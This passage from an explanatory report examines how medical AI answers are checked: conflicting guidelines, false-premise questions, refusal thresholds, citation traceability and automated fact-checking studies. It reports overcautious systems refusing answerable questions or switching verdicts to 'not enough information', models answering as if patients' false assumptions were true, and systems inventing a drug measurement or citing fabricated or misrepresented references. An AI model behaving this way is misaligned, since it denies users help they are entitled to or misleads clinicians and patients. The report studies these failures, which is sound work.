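Telling a model to prefer the new guideline helps a little. When Zeng and colleagues tried this on a small model, the share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but they detected no change in how often the model incorporated the full revision. Removing the old guideline from the collection would probably work better, although they didn't test that. If the collection holds only the old version, as with the pre-2016 metformin label, no instruction can help.

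Two current guidelines can also conflict. Different organizations write them, often for one disease at a time, and *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) attributes most conflicts to this fragmentation. The problem is worst for patients with several diseases, because guidelines for different diseases may recommend incompatible treatments.

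*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much contradictory sources harm models' answers. Five models answered questions about medicines from research abstracts, and software compared their wording with official Australian patient leaflets. The paper reports that word overlap fell by an average of 18.2% when the models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of those most similar to the question, but the scores in its results table give a fall of about 13%. Overlap also fell by about 9% when the models received the *least* contradictory abstracts, so most of the harm probably came from less relevant passages. The study is therefore weak evidence that contradictions make models' answers worse.

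The more serious danger may be that the reader never learns that the sources disagree. *ARCagent* (2026) concerns chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), on which guidelines contradict each other. It points out that ordinary retrieval returns the most relevant passage without flagging any conflict. For instance, the FDA and the 2022 consensus disagree on whether to start metformin at an eGFR of 38. If the search returns only one of the two documents, the answer will be an unqualified no or yes with a real citation, and a claim check would pass either. The retriever therefore has to search specifically for disagreement, and the answer should report both positions with their dates.

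### Questions that rest on a false premise

Sometimes the user asks the wrong question. Suppose a woman who takes insulin for diabetes has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how best to remove the splinter she thinks is in it. She needs a doctor to look at the toe the same day, because foot infections can spread quickly in people with diabetes. A model could accurately summarize an excellent page on removing splinters, with every claim traceable to a good source, and still not tell her to see a doctor.

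*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 real questions of this kind from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply to patients. GPT-5 searched 33,090 exchanges for ones where the clinician had corrected the patient's assumption and answered a different question. A physician checked 300 of its selections and rejected only seven. The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models. An LLM judge recorded whether each answer corrected at least one false assumption and whether it still gave the advice the patient had asked for.

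| | Corrected a false assumption | Still answered as if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 75% | 67% |
| GPT-5, told the false assumptions | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with retrieval | 69% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, told the false assumptions | 99% | 33% |

Many answers warned the patient and then explained how to do what they had warned against. The three open models also gave the requested advice in 74% to 80% of cases. With retrieval, all five models gave it less often but corrected fewer assumptions.

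Even when told which assumptions were false, Claude went along with the premise in a third of cases, so failing to spot the mistake is only part of the problem. Sambara and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to be helpful by answering the question asked, whereas a good clinician sometimes refuses to.

The marking was strict, since any instructions for removing the splinter counted against a model even if it also sent the patient to the emergency department. The test also doesn't show how often models correct patients who were right. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may do better. But the problem is difficult for any pipeline that relies on checking sources, because the sources can all be accurate.

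### Closed collections and open search

A closed collection contains only documents that someone has approved. UpToDate Expert AI draws on one. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes another system that does, answering questions from the guidelines of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). An auditor can list every document in the collection, check its date and remove it when a new version appears. If an answer is wrong, the developer can find out whether the document was missing, outdated or misread. With open web search, nobody can inspect all the possible sources in advance, and a page may change after the model has cited it.

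A closed collection has gaps. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) notes that evidence on new treatments often appears faster than experts can add it to works such as UpToDate. Narrowing the collection doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate, either. When Kim, Sohn and colleagues restricted their system to medical reference works, it did worse on the journal cases, and only the full mixture of sources improved results on every type of question.

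The best comparison of commercial systems favors a specialized tool, but doesn't settle which kind of collection of sources is better. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. On source quality, the difference was 38.8 points, although the physicians in that analysis saw the text of the answers without the citations.

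OpenEvidence ran the survey using questions its own users had asked, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. The margins show which answer doctors preferred, but both answers in a pair could have been wrong. Feng and colleagues credit engineering and customization in general for the result, and cite another study in which general-purpose tools performed better.

A closed collection seems better for an answer bank, because editors have time to notice and fill gaps before publication. A live system could search its approved documents first and search elsewhere only when they contain no answer, as long as it shows the reviewer which claims came from outside sources.

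### When a system should decline

A system should decline to answer mainly when evidence is missing. If two guidelines conflict, describing both serves the reader better, and a patient with a false belief needs a correction. When the passages don't establish an answer, or the record lacks something essential such as a recent kidney test, the system should say so. In a drug-research example from *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), a database held no measurement of how the heart drug amiodarone acts on a particular protein. DrugClaw, which is limited to a fixed set of sources, replied "I do not know", while a rival system invented a plausible number.

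We can extend the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues to show when a system should decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *L* points and declining loses *C* points, because somebody then has to find the answer another way. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so the system should answer when *p* is greater than (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). If a wrong answer loses three points, deducting half a point for declining lowers the threshold from 75% to 62.5%. A busy emergency doctor at night and an editor preparing an answer bank would reasonably choose different thresholds. The rule assumes that the system can estimate *p*, but *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites evidence that a model's stated confidence is unreliable.

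A strict system refuses too many questions. *MARO* (2026) reports tests on Korean policy reports in which one system refused all ten unanswerable questions but also 18 of the 90 answerable ones, so nearly two-thirds of its refusals were unnecessary. In about half of those 18 cases, the search had found supporting evidence but the model still refused, probably because its instructions were so strict. Another system refused none of the ten unanswerable questions outright and mostly gave hedged replies, which an evaluator could count as either proper caution or unsupported answers.

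The software that checks a model's output can also cause refusals. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which a validation step changed some verdicts to "not enough information" and reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%. Judging by the overall results, the model seemed too cautious. The researchers found the real cause only when they recorded each verdict before and after validation.

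Developers can make any system look more accurate by having it decline the hard questions, so an error rate means little without the share of questions answered. A system can also decline only part of a question. For the man on metformin, a system that had his scan in its input but found no passage on contrast dye could still give the dose and state that its sources didn't cover the scan, so the reviewing clinician would know what to look up.

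## Requiring every claim to be traceable to a source

A clinician who doubts a claim can look it up quickly only if the answer shows where it came from. Many products now attach references to their answers, but a reference may lead to a 100-page guideline or to a single sentence. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, points out that a list of sources is not the same as traceability. The reader still has to find out which source, if any, supports each claim.

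### From a link to a quotation

A citation can lead to a document, a section, a sentence or a verbatim quotation printed next to the claim.

A link to a document lets a reader check that the source exists and decide whether to trust its publisher. Primary care doctors in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described doing this, and it gave them a sense of security. But a real source may not support the claim. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the references supported the claims. That would have been far more work, because there were about 33 citations per prompt and a single source can be as long as the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on high blood pressure,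 which is 105 pages.

A link to a section shortens the search for the supporting passage. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a RAG tool cited its guideline, with chapters and recommendation numbers, in 89.3% of answers. Human raters still found hallucinations in 7.3% of its answers, possibly because the tool had misread the guideline, so readers need to follow the links. The blood pressure guideline's section on hypertensive emergencies is about 900 words, judging by the copy that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared for *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of quotations in medical answers. At 240 words a minute, it takes nearly four minutes to read.

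A link to a specific sentence should cut this to well under a minute, including time to look at the sentences around it. With a quotation, the reader doesn't have to open the source. GPT-5.4's quotations in the same study averaged about 25 words, which take about six seconds to read, although deciding whether they support the claim takes longer.

These times are estimates from the length of the text. For comparison, *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that researchers spent between 10 minutes and an hour per review evaluating and fact-checking models' answers. Three of the four models gave no citations.

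A model can miscopy or invent a quotation, although software can detect this by searching the source for the exact words. A short quotation can also leave out an exception in the next sentence, so the reader needs a link to the surrounding section as well.

If the invented answer about metformin came with only a link, a reader would have to read the whole FDA document to discover that it doesn't give the 1,000 mg dose. If the model had to quote the FDA, it could still leave the quotation out, make one up or quote a passage that doesn't mention the dose, but each of these faults is easier to spot than a misleading link.

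### Testing quotations step by step

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models for all three faults. They used four American guidelines on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. A small model wrote three questions for each of 74 guideline subsections, 222 in total. One of the three asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the matter with a patient.

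Another model then chose the relevant sections for each question. All 14 models received the same selection, so differences between their scores couldn't come from the search. The models had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a short, word-for-word quotation from one of the sections.

To mark the answers, software removed the quotations, split the remaining text into sentences and kept the sentences that made a clinical claim. It then calculated four measures:

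- Citation coverage is the share of claim sentences that have a citation directly attached.
- Verbatim compliance is the share of citations whose quotation really appears in the cited section. The test ignores differences in capitals, spacing and similar formatting, and lets the model shorten a quotation with an ellipsis.
- Claim support is the share of claim sentences that the attached quotations fully establish, counting only sentences with at least one genuine quotation. An LLM judge decides this from the question, the sentence and the quotations alone. A more lenient version also counts partial support.
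- The certified claim rate is the share of all claim sentences that have a genuine quotation and full support.

The certified claim rate is therefore the share of claim sentences with a genuine quotation, multiplied by the claim support rate. For GPT-5.4 this is 0.983 × 0.769, or 75.6%. The table shows two models' results on each test.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim sentences | 536 | 658 |
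| With a citation | 535 (99.8%) | 645 (98.0%) |
| With a genuine quotation | 527 (98.3%) | 645 (98.0%) |
| With at least partial support | 527 (98.3%) | 643 (97.7%) |
| With full support (certified claim rate) | 405 (75.6%) | 244 (37.1%) |
| With full support after a second search | 497 (92.7%) | 560 (85.1%) |

Both models were very good at quoting. Claude Opus 5 gave 1,065 quotations, essentially all of them genuine, but they fully supported little more than a third of its claim sentences. A company could truthfully advertise "verified quotations for 98% of claims" even though most of those claims would contain something the reader couldn't confirm from the quotations.

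Some smaller models failed earlier. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so only 49.6% of its claim sentences had one attached. Nearly a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations failed the verbatim test. But GPT-5 mini, also a smaller model, had the highest certified claim rate of all, at 78.3%.

The results vary somewhat between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the whole test three times and used the first run for their main results. Both models in the table scored lowest in that run. Across the three runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 41.2%.

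### Why most failures are partial

In 347 of the 401 cases where Claude Opus 5's quotation did not fully support the sentence it was cited for, the quotation supported part of the sentence but lacked a detail. For example, one answer recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

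In 40 of the other 54 cases, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the source. It applied one to too many patients in nine cases and presented an association as a cause in five. These errors are rarer but seem more dangerous, because a reader who sees a quotation on the right subject may not notice that "may" has become "should". The judge found no quotation from either model that contradicted its claim.

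The scores are low partly because the study grades whole sentences, and one sentence can contain several claims in the sense used here. A sentence with five details fails if the quotations cover only four. More than half of Claude Opus 5's sentences with quotations had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But length doesn't explain the whole gap between the two models. Among sentences of fewer than 25 words, Claude Opus 5's quotations gave full support 59% of the time and GPT-5.4's 81%.

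The instructions also mattered. Zhang and colleagues had asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", which may have encouraged models to quote too little. When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Across all the models, the quotations became about a quarter longer, which seems a small drawback given the improvement.

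The judge may also have been a little strict. Two of the researchers labeled 70 examples themselves. They agreed with all 30 of the judge's verdicts of full support but thought four or five of its 30 verdicts of partial support should have been full. If the judge was equally strict with Claude Opus 5, the model's real rate in the main run was about 46%, still far below GPT-5.4's.

Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had already received. For sentences with an unsupported detail, the researchers gave an LLM the claim and all of those sections and asked it to copy a passage that established the missing part. Software accepted the passage only if it appeared in the source. This worked for 316 of the 345 Claude Opus 5 sentences they tried, which raised the share with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The model had apparently used the evidence without quoting enough of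 it.

The 85.1% figure is probably a little high, because no second judge confirmed that the new passages filled the gaps. Still, a developer could run this search before the clinician sees the draft. In this test, the search would have left 98 of Claude Opus 5's sentences and 39 of GPT-5.4's without full support, and the clinician could start with those.

The questions were also easier than real ones, because a model wrote them from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers.

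### What an earlier audit of web links found

A model that cites the open web must find a suitable source and represent it correctly. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SourceCheckup, a tool that measures how often models do both.

Researchers collected 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, UpToDate and the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into individual statements, while software downloaded the linked pages. GPT-4 compared every statement with every source listed in the same answer, and a statement passed if at least one source supported it.

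| | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search almost eliminated broken links, but nearly a third of the statements still lacked support. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), a summary by four of the researchers, gives two examples. GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction, but its source discussed only biphasic ones. The model also stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its source concluded the opposite.

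The failures were concentrated in certain answers. GPT-4 with search made about six statements per answer, and 69.4% of its statements were supported. If support for each statement had been independent, only about 10% of answers would have been fully supported, but 54.3% were. One reason is that the model gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, so every statement in them failed. If those answers were about as long as the others, roughly 87% of the statements in answers with sources were supported. The audit therefore found two problems, answers without sources and unsupported statements in answers with them. Software can easily fix the first by rejecting any answer without sources.

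Support also varied widely with the type of question. The sources cited by GPT-4 with search supported every statement in nearly 80% of its answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but in only about 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit. The Reddit questions were the closest of the three sets to what patients ask, but they were more open-ended, and no single page was likely to answer them.

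The automated check seems accurate enough for these conclusions. Doctors reviewed 110 statement-source pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed with it on 105. But Wu and colleagues queried the models in January 2024, and newer ones should do better.

Models still give unreliable references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on a 2024 exam for trainee orthopedic surgeons. The model did at least as well as senior trainees, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some in correct answers with sound reasoning.

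The SourceCheckup audit gave a model credit if the support was anywhere on a web page, however long, so a reader might still have to search for it. Zhang and colleagues required the support to be in the quotation itself. A reader can therefore check GPT-5.4's claims much faster than GPT-4's, even though their scores of 75.6% and 69.4% look similar.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can cite sources as it writes, or a separate step can search for them afterward. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on yes-or-no biomedical questions that also required an explanation.

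They measured citation recall, which is the share of statements that the attached citations together fully support, and citation precision, which is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. An answer with one statement, one citation that fully supports it and nine irrelevant citations would have 100% recall but 10% precision. The table gives GPT-4o's results on BioASQ, a standard set of biomedical questions.

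| | Correct yes-or-no answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, then write and cite together | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| Write from memory, then search for citations | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| Search, write and cite, then search again for each statement | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Writing answers from memory and then searching for citations gave much better citations than searching first, but the answers were less accurate. On a second set of questions, PubMedQA, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 50.6%. The combined method, which Wang and colleagues call MedCite, kept the accuracy of searching first and had the best citations on both sets.

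One experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that choosing a system by its citation scores can mean choosing the less accurate one. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, retrieval raised the share of correct answers from 71.4% to 82.9%, but citation recall fell from 59.1% to 49.0%. They explain that a citation can support a statement that is irrelevant to the question.

The search method that works best for finding citations also differs from the one that works best for background reading. For a statement about chlorotoxin, a dense retriever returned a document about calitoxin, another toxin with a similar description. Keyword search had higher citation recall (77.5% against 65.9%) because a citation has to be about exactly the right substance.

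The comparison in the table changes two things at once, since the model that cited afterwards also wrote without sources. ArchEHR-QA, a 2025 dataset by Soni and Demner-Fushman, separates them better. It pairs patients' questions with excerpts from hospital notes, and experts marked which sentences in the notes matter for each answer. The researchers tested three open models, which had the notes from the start. The models either cited sentences while writing, wrote the answer and then added citations, or picked out the relevant sentences and wrote only from those. Writing first and citing afterwards consistently worked best, probably because a separate step can compare a finished sentence with the whole source.

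But a citation found afterwards shows only that some source agrees with the claim. The model may still have produced the claim from memory. A search for only supporting passages can also miss a dispute, such as the one over starting metformin at an eGFR of 38, so the second search should look for contradicting passages too.

### Correct judgments that no passage supports

A model can also reach the right conclusion without evidence that a reader can find. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. The models assessed the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials rather than answering medical questions. Risk of bias is the risk that flaws in a trial's design or reporting distorted its results.

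The models answered a standard set of questions about each trial and explained their answers. For each answer, a keyword search retrieved five passages from the trial report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported it. The researchers also compared the models' assessments with those of human reviewers.

The passages supported only 60% to 65% of the models' assessments. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 64.3%. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, its overall verdicts always matched the human reviewers', but the passages supported only about 63% of those verdicts. The abstract reports 90% to 98% accuracy on the individual types of bias, but the results table has figures as low as 78%.

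The models did not necessarily invent the other 35% to 40%. The share with support rose when the judge received three passages instead of one, and rose again with five. The researchers tried no more than five, so a wider search might have found support for more of the assessments. Some correct assessments may also have no passage to quote. If a report never says how patients were assigned to treatments, the correct assessment is that the information is missing, and no single passage can establish that. Likewise, a reviewer has to search the whole guideline to confirm a medical answer that says "the guideline gives no dose for this group".

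Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter, cites the 60% to 65% figure as a sign of how much medical answers need checking. The study is weak evidence for that because its task was so different. It is better evidence that agreement with experts doesn't make an assessment traceable.

### What an audit trail must record

Citations help someone who reads the answer today. They may not be enough if a patient is harmed and an investigator asks six months later why the answer recommended a drug. The investigator also needs an audit trail, a record of how the system produced the answer and who approved it.

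*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a log that would store the time, the user, the question, the patient data the system consulted, the documents it retrieved, the sentences behind each claim and the final answer. The log would also record every update to the collection of sources, so that an auditor could see what the system had available on a given day. Alu and Oluwadare have not built a prototype, so nobody knows whether the log would work at the speed they expect or whether clinicians would use it.

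Their sample log entry also has no field for the model version or for a clinician's edits. A pipeline that ends in sign-off needs both. For the answer about metformin, the record should contain at least the following:

- The version of each source. "FDA metformin label" isn't enough, because the label's rule on kidney function changed in 2016.
- The retrieved text. With only the document's name, an investigator can't tell whether the search missed the rule on contrast dye or the model ignored it.
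- The model version and its instructions. One changed instruction moved Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate from 37.1% to 54.0%, so the model's name alone doesn't explain its behavior.
- The draft, every edit and the sign-off, with names and times. Edits can introduce errors, as they did with g-AMIE, and an investigator who saw only the final text might blame the model for a reviewer's mistake.

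The record must include the answer itself, because running the model again may not reproduce it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with identical settings, the number of claims and the share that were fully supported changed each time.

Privacy makes a complete record harder to keep. Alu and Oluwadare would store the patient data in the log only as hashes, short codes calculated from the data. An investigator could use a hash to detect that a record had been altered but not to reconstruct it, so the hospital would also have to keep the original data as they were when the system read them. If a patient's eGFR was 38 on the day of the answer and the record later showed 52, the investigator would need to know the earlier value.

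A log of the model's "reasoning" is of limited use. As Ashoo notes, the model generates its explanation just as it generates the answer, so the explanation may not describe how it reached the conclusion. The retrieved text at least shows what material the model was given.

### When every citation is accurate and the conclusion is wrong

An answer can pass all these tests and still harm a patient because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, a fully supported claim may be incorrect, incomplete or unsafe.

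Ashoo separates three kinds of checking. A source check confirms that the reference exists and contains what the answer attributes to it. An interpretation check confirms that the answer reflects the source accurately, including which patients a study excluded, how strong the evidence was and whether other findings conflict with it. A synthesis check, which Ashoo calls summary verification, confirms that the conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits the patient.

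Traceability makes it much easier to check claims against their sources. A reader can compare a claim with a quotation in seconds, and software can confirm that the quotation is genuine.

Traceability helps less with interpretation. Suppose an answer recommends that the 67-year-old man stop taking metformin, quoting the FDA's advice against starting the drug at an eGFR between 30 and 45 and the eGFR of 38 in his record. Both quotations are accurate, but he already takes metformin, and the advice is about starting it. An attentive reader could notice the word "starting", but would have to open the document to find the FDA's advice on continuing the drug.

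Traceability helps least when an answer combines claims from different sources. A man with angina, which is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart, may also have erectile dysfunction. One guideline supports nitrates for angina, and another supports sildenafil for erectile dysfunction. An answer that recommended both could quote each guideline accurately, but the two drugs together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Each claim is correct for its own condition, so a reviewer who followed every link might miss the danger unless they knew about the interaction or thought to look for one.

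Omissions also have no citation to check. The metformin answer ignored the CT scan, for example, and even a perfect certified claim rate would not reveal that.

Citations might even make such errors harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that readers often treat the presence of citations as proof, and a reviewer who has just confirmed six quotations may feel that the answer is verified. Marking any conclusion that does not appear in a single source could partly address this. For the man with angina, the advice to combine the drugs would be labeled as the model's own inference, and the reviewer would know that it needed clinical judgment.

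Confirming such an inference can take as long as working out the answer from scratch, so Ashoo asks how much work the AI has saved. Ashoo also notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians find errors of synthesis when every citation is accurate.

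## Automated checks before a clinician sees the answer

Reviewers have little time, so developers use software to check the draft for faults before a clinician sees it. The software can apply fixed rules or use an LLM judge.

A fixed rule gives the same result every time it runs on the same text. A script can search a source for a quotation, look up a diagnosis code in the official list or compare a dose with the usual range. Rules are inexpensive, and anyone can see why a draft failed, but each rule covers only the fault its programmer had in mind. A rule that checked only the usual range for metformin would accept 2,000 mg a day for the man with an eGFR of 38. Catching that dose would require a rule that included kidney function and software that could find the eGFR in his record.

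An LLM judge can compare meanings, so it could detect that the FDA document doesn't set the 1,000 mg dose. But the judge can also make mistakes, and nobody can list in advance the cases where it will.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The method called atomic fact-checking uses a language model both to judge claims and to correct them. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a system with five steps:

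1. The model writes an answer from the seven guideline passages closest to the question.
2. It splits the answer into single claims. The median answer had seven.
3. For each claim, the software searches the guidelines again and retrieves the seven closest passages. The model compares the claim with these passages and with the question, then marks it true or false.
4. The model rewrites each false claim and checks it again, for up to three rounds.
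5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected claims.

The third step includes the question because a guideline can't confirm a patient's age or test results. Without the question, the model might mark correct details about the patient as false.

The invented answer about metformin contains at least three claims the system would check: the dose, its attribution to the FDA and the kidney test in a year. A new search for the attribution should bring up the FDA document, and the model could then remove the false reference. But every search starts from a claim already in the answer, so the system would find the rule on contrast dye, which the answer omits, only by luck.

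Vladika and colleagues used GPT-4o for all five steps and had people with medical training assess the results on 215 questions. They had refined the instructions using the first set in the table. The tumor board cases came from real meetings at which specialists decide how to treat cancer patients.

| | Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumor board cases | Neurology |
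|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| False claims that the system flagged | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged claims that were really false | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers that improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers that got worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

On the three sets not used for tuning, the system missed about half of the false claims. The abstract's hallucination detection rate of up to 80% comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 0% to 50% of hallucinations, depending on the set. These percentages are based on very few cases, since 1% of the 519 tumor board claims is only about five.

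The most encouraging result is that half of the tumor board answers improved. Vladika and colleagues suggest that answers about real cases improve more because no guideline passage contains a ready answer, which leaves more to correct. However, one supervised scientist rated those answers, whereas four physicians independently rated the answers to the 60 new cancer questions.

Adding four worked examples to the instructions raised the detection rate from 44% to 78%, but the share of flagged claims that were actually false fell from 95% to 61%. The researchers preferred the higher detection rate because the rewriting step can dismiss false alarms, though it doesn't always do so. In the tumor board cases, the model turned 17% of the wrongly flagged claims into false ones. When Llama 3 70B ran the system on the tuning questions, it turned half of the wrongly flagged claims into false ones. A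 developer could avoid this problem by showing the flags to the clinician instead of rewriting automatically, but the clinician would need more time to review the answer.

A medical model isn't necessarily better than a general one at detecting false claims. MedGemma 27B detected 83% of false claims on the tuning questions, against 46% for its general counterpart, Gemma 3 27B. But OpenBioLLM 70B detected only 33%, against 61% for Llama 3 70B. Each model was checking its own answers, so the differences partly reflect the kinds of errors each one made.

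### Smaller models gain more

Vladika and colleagues also ran the method on AMEGA, a benchmark with 135 questions about 20 patient cases. GPT-4o graded the answers against 1,337 criteria. All 16 models scored better after fact-checking, and smaller models tended to gain more (the correlation between the gain and the logarithm of model size was −0.75). This could matter to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

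The researchers compared the method with self-refine, in which a model criticizes its own answer and then rewrites it. In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training.

| | Starting score | Gain from atomic fact-checking | Gain from self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | +4.4 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
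| Gemma 3 27B | 18.1 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | +1.1 | +2.9 |

Fact-checking was significantly better than self-refine for Llama 3.2 and MedGemma, but significantly worse for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that a general critique can add points the answer lacked, while fact-checking mostly changes claims already there. Gemini's starting scores may have been low because the researchers wrote the instructions for GPT models.

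Atomic fact-checking uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone, so it is slower and more expensive. But it can link each claim to a guideline passage, which self-refine doesn't do. On the 60 new cancer questions, GPT-4o ranked the right passage first 75% of the time and in its top three 91.9% of the time.

### Whether more trust means better detection

Vladika and colleagues cite a 2026 randomized trial by Adams, Marx and others on AI recommendations for cancer treatment. Clinicians trusted the recommendations substantially more when they were presented as separate claims linked to guidelines than when they came with traditional explanations.

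Higher trust helps only if clinicians trust correct answers more and remain suspicious of wrong ones. If a display raised trust in every answer equally, clinicians would probably find fewer errors. The reported result concerns trust, so we can't tell from it whether clinicians found more errors.

Research on other kinds of explanation is mixed. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a 45-study review, which found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust but may also make them trust incorrect recommendations too much. Digital Health Insights describes a more favorable result, in which explanations written by a language model didn't necessarily make physicians more accurate but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Experience also seems to matter, since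 medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

A link to a guideline, unlike an explanation, lets the reader check the claim against something the model didn't write. But a clinician who sees seven claims all marked "true" has little reason to open the links. On the questions not used for tuning, about half of the false claims would have been marked "true".

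### A three-step system for questions about a patient's record

*UIC at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Arvan, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system, built at the University of Illinois Chicago for the ArchEHR-QA dataset of patients' questions and hospital notes. GPT-4o first labels each piece of evidence as relevant, supplementary or not relevant, giving a reason before it chooses the label. It then writes an answer from the evidence it selected. A quality-control step checks the answer's structure, citations and length, and sends it back for revision if it falls short.

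These checks mostly concern form. To assess the content, the researchers ran an LLM judge on the finished answers. Software split each answer into short statements, and the judge checked whether the notes supported each one. For one patient with a fungal infection, the notes supported two statements about laboratory findings. They didn't support a third, that treatment began after doctors had confirmed the findings, so the answer scored 66.7%. Across the test set, the score was 82.0%.

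The citations had an F1 score of only 51.6%, which measures how closely the sentences an answer cites match those that human annotators had marked as evidence. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of cited sentences that the annotators had marked and *R* is the share of marked sentences that the answer cites. An answer can agree with the notes and still score badly because it cites minor details or leaves out essential evidence, so the score doesn't mean that about half of the statements were false. A developer who reported only the 82.0% would hide the low citation score.

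No medical professional reviewed the answers, which Arvan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The 82.0% therefore depends entirely on the judge.

### Checking text against the whole record

VeriFact, a system from Stanford, has been compared with clinicians in much more detail. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) designed it to check text about a patient against all the other notes in the patient's record. It splits both the text and the record into short statements. For each statement in the text, it retrieves the most relevant statements from the record, with their dates and note types. A judge then marks the statement in the text as supported, not supported or not addressed.

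One model-written summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. According to the summary, doctors put in a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse, but according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians assessed 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Doctors wrote some of the summaries and a model wrote the others. Three clinicians judged each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per judgment, which shows why hospitals would like to automate this checking.

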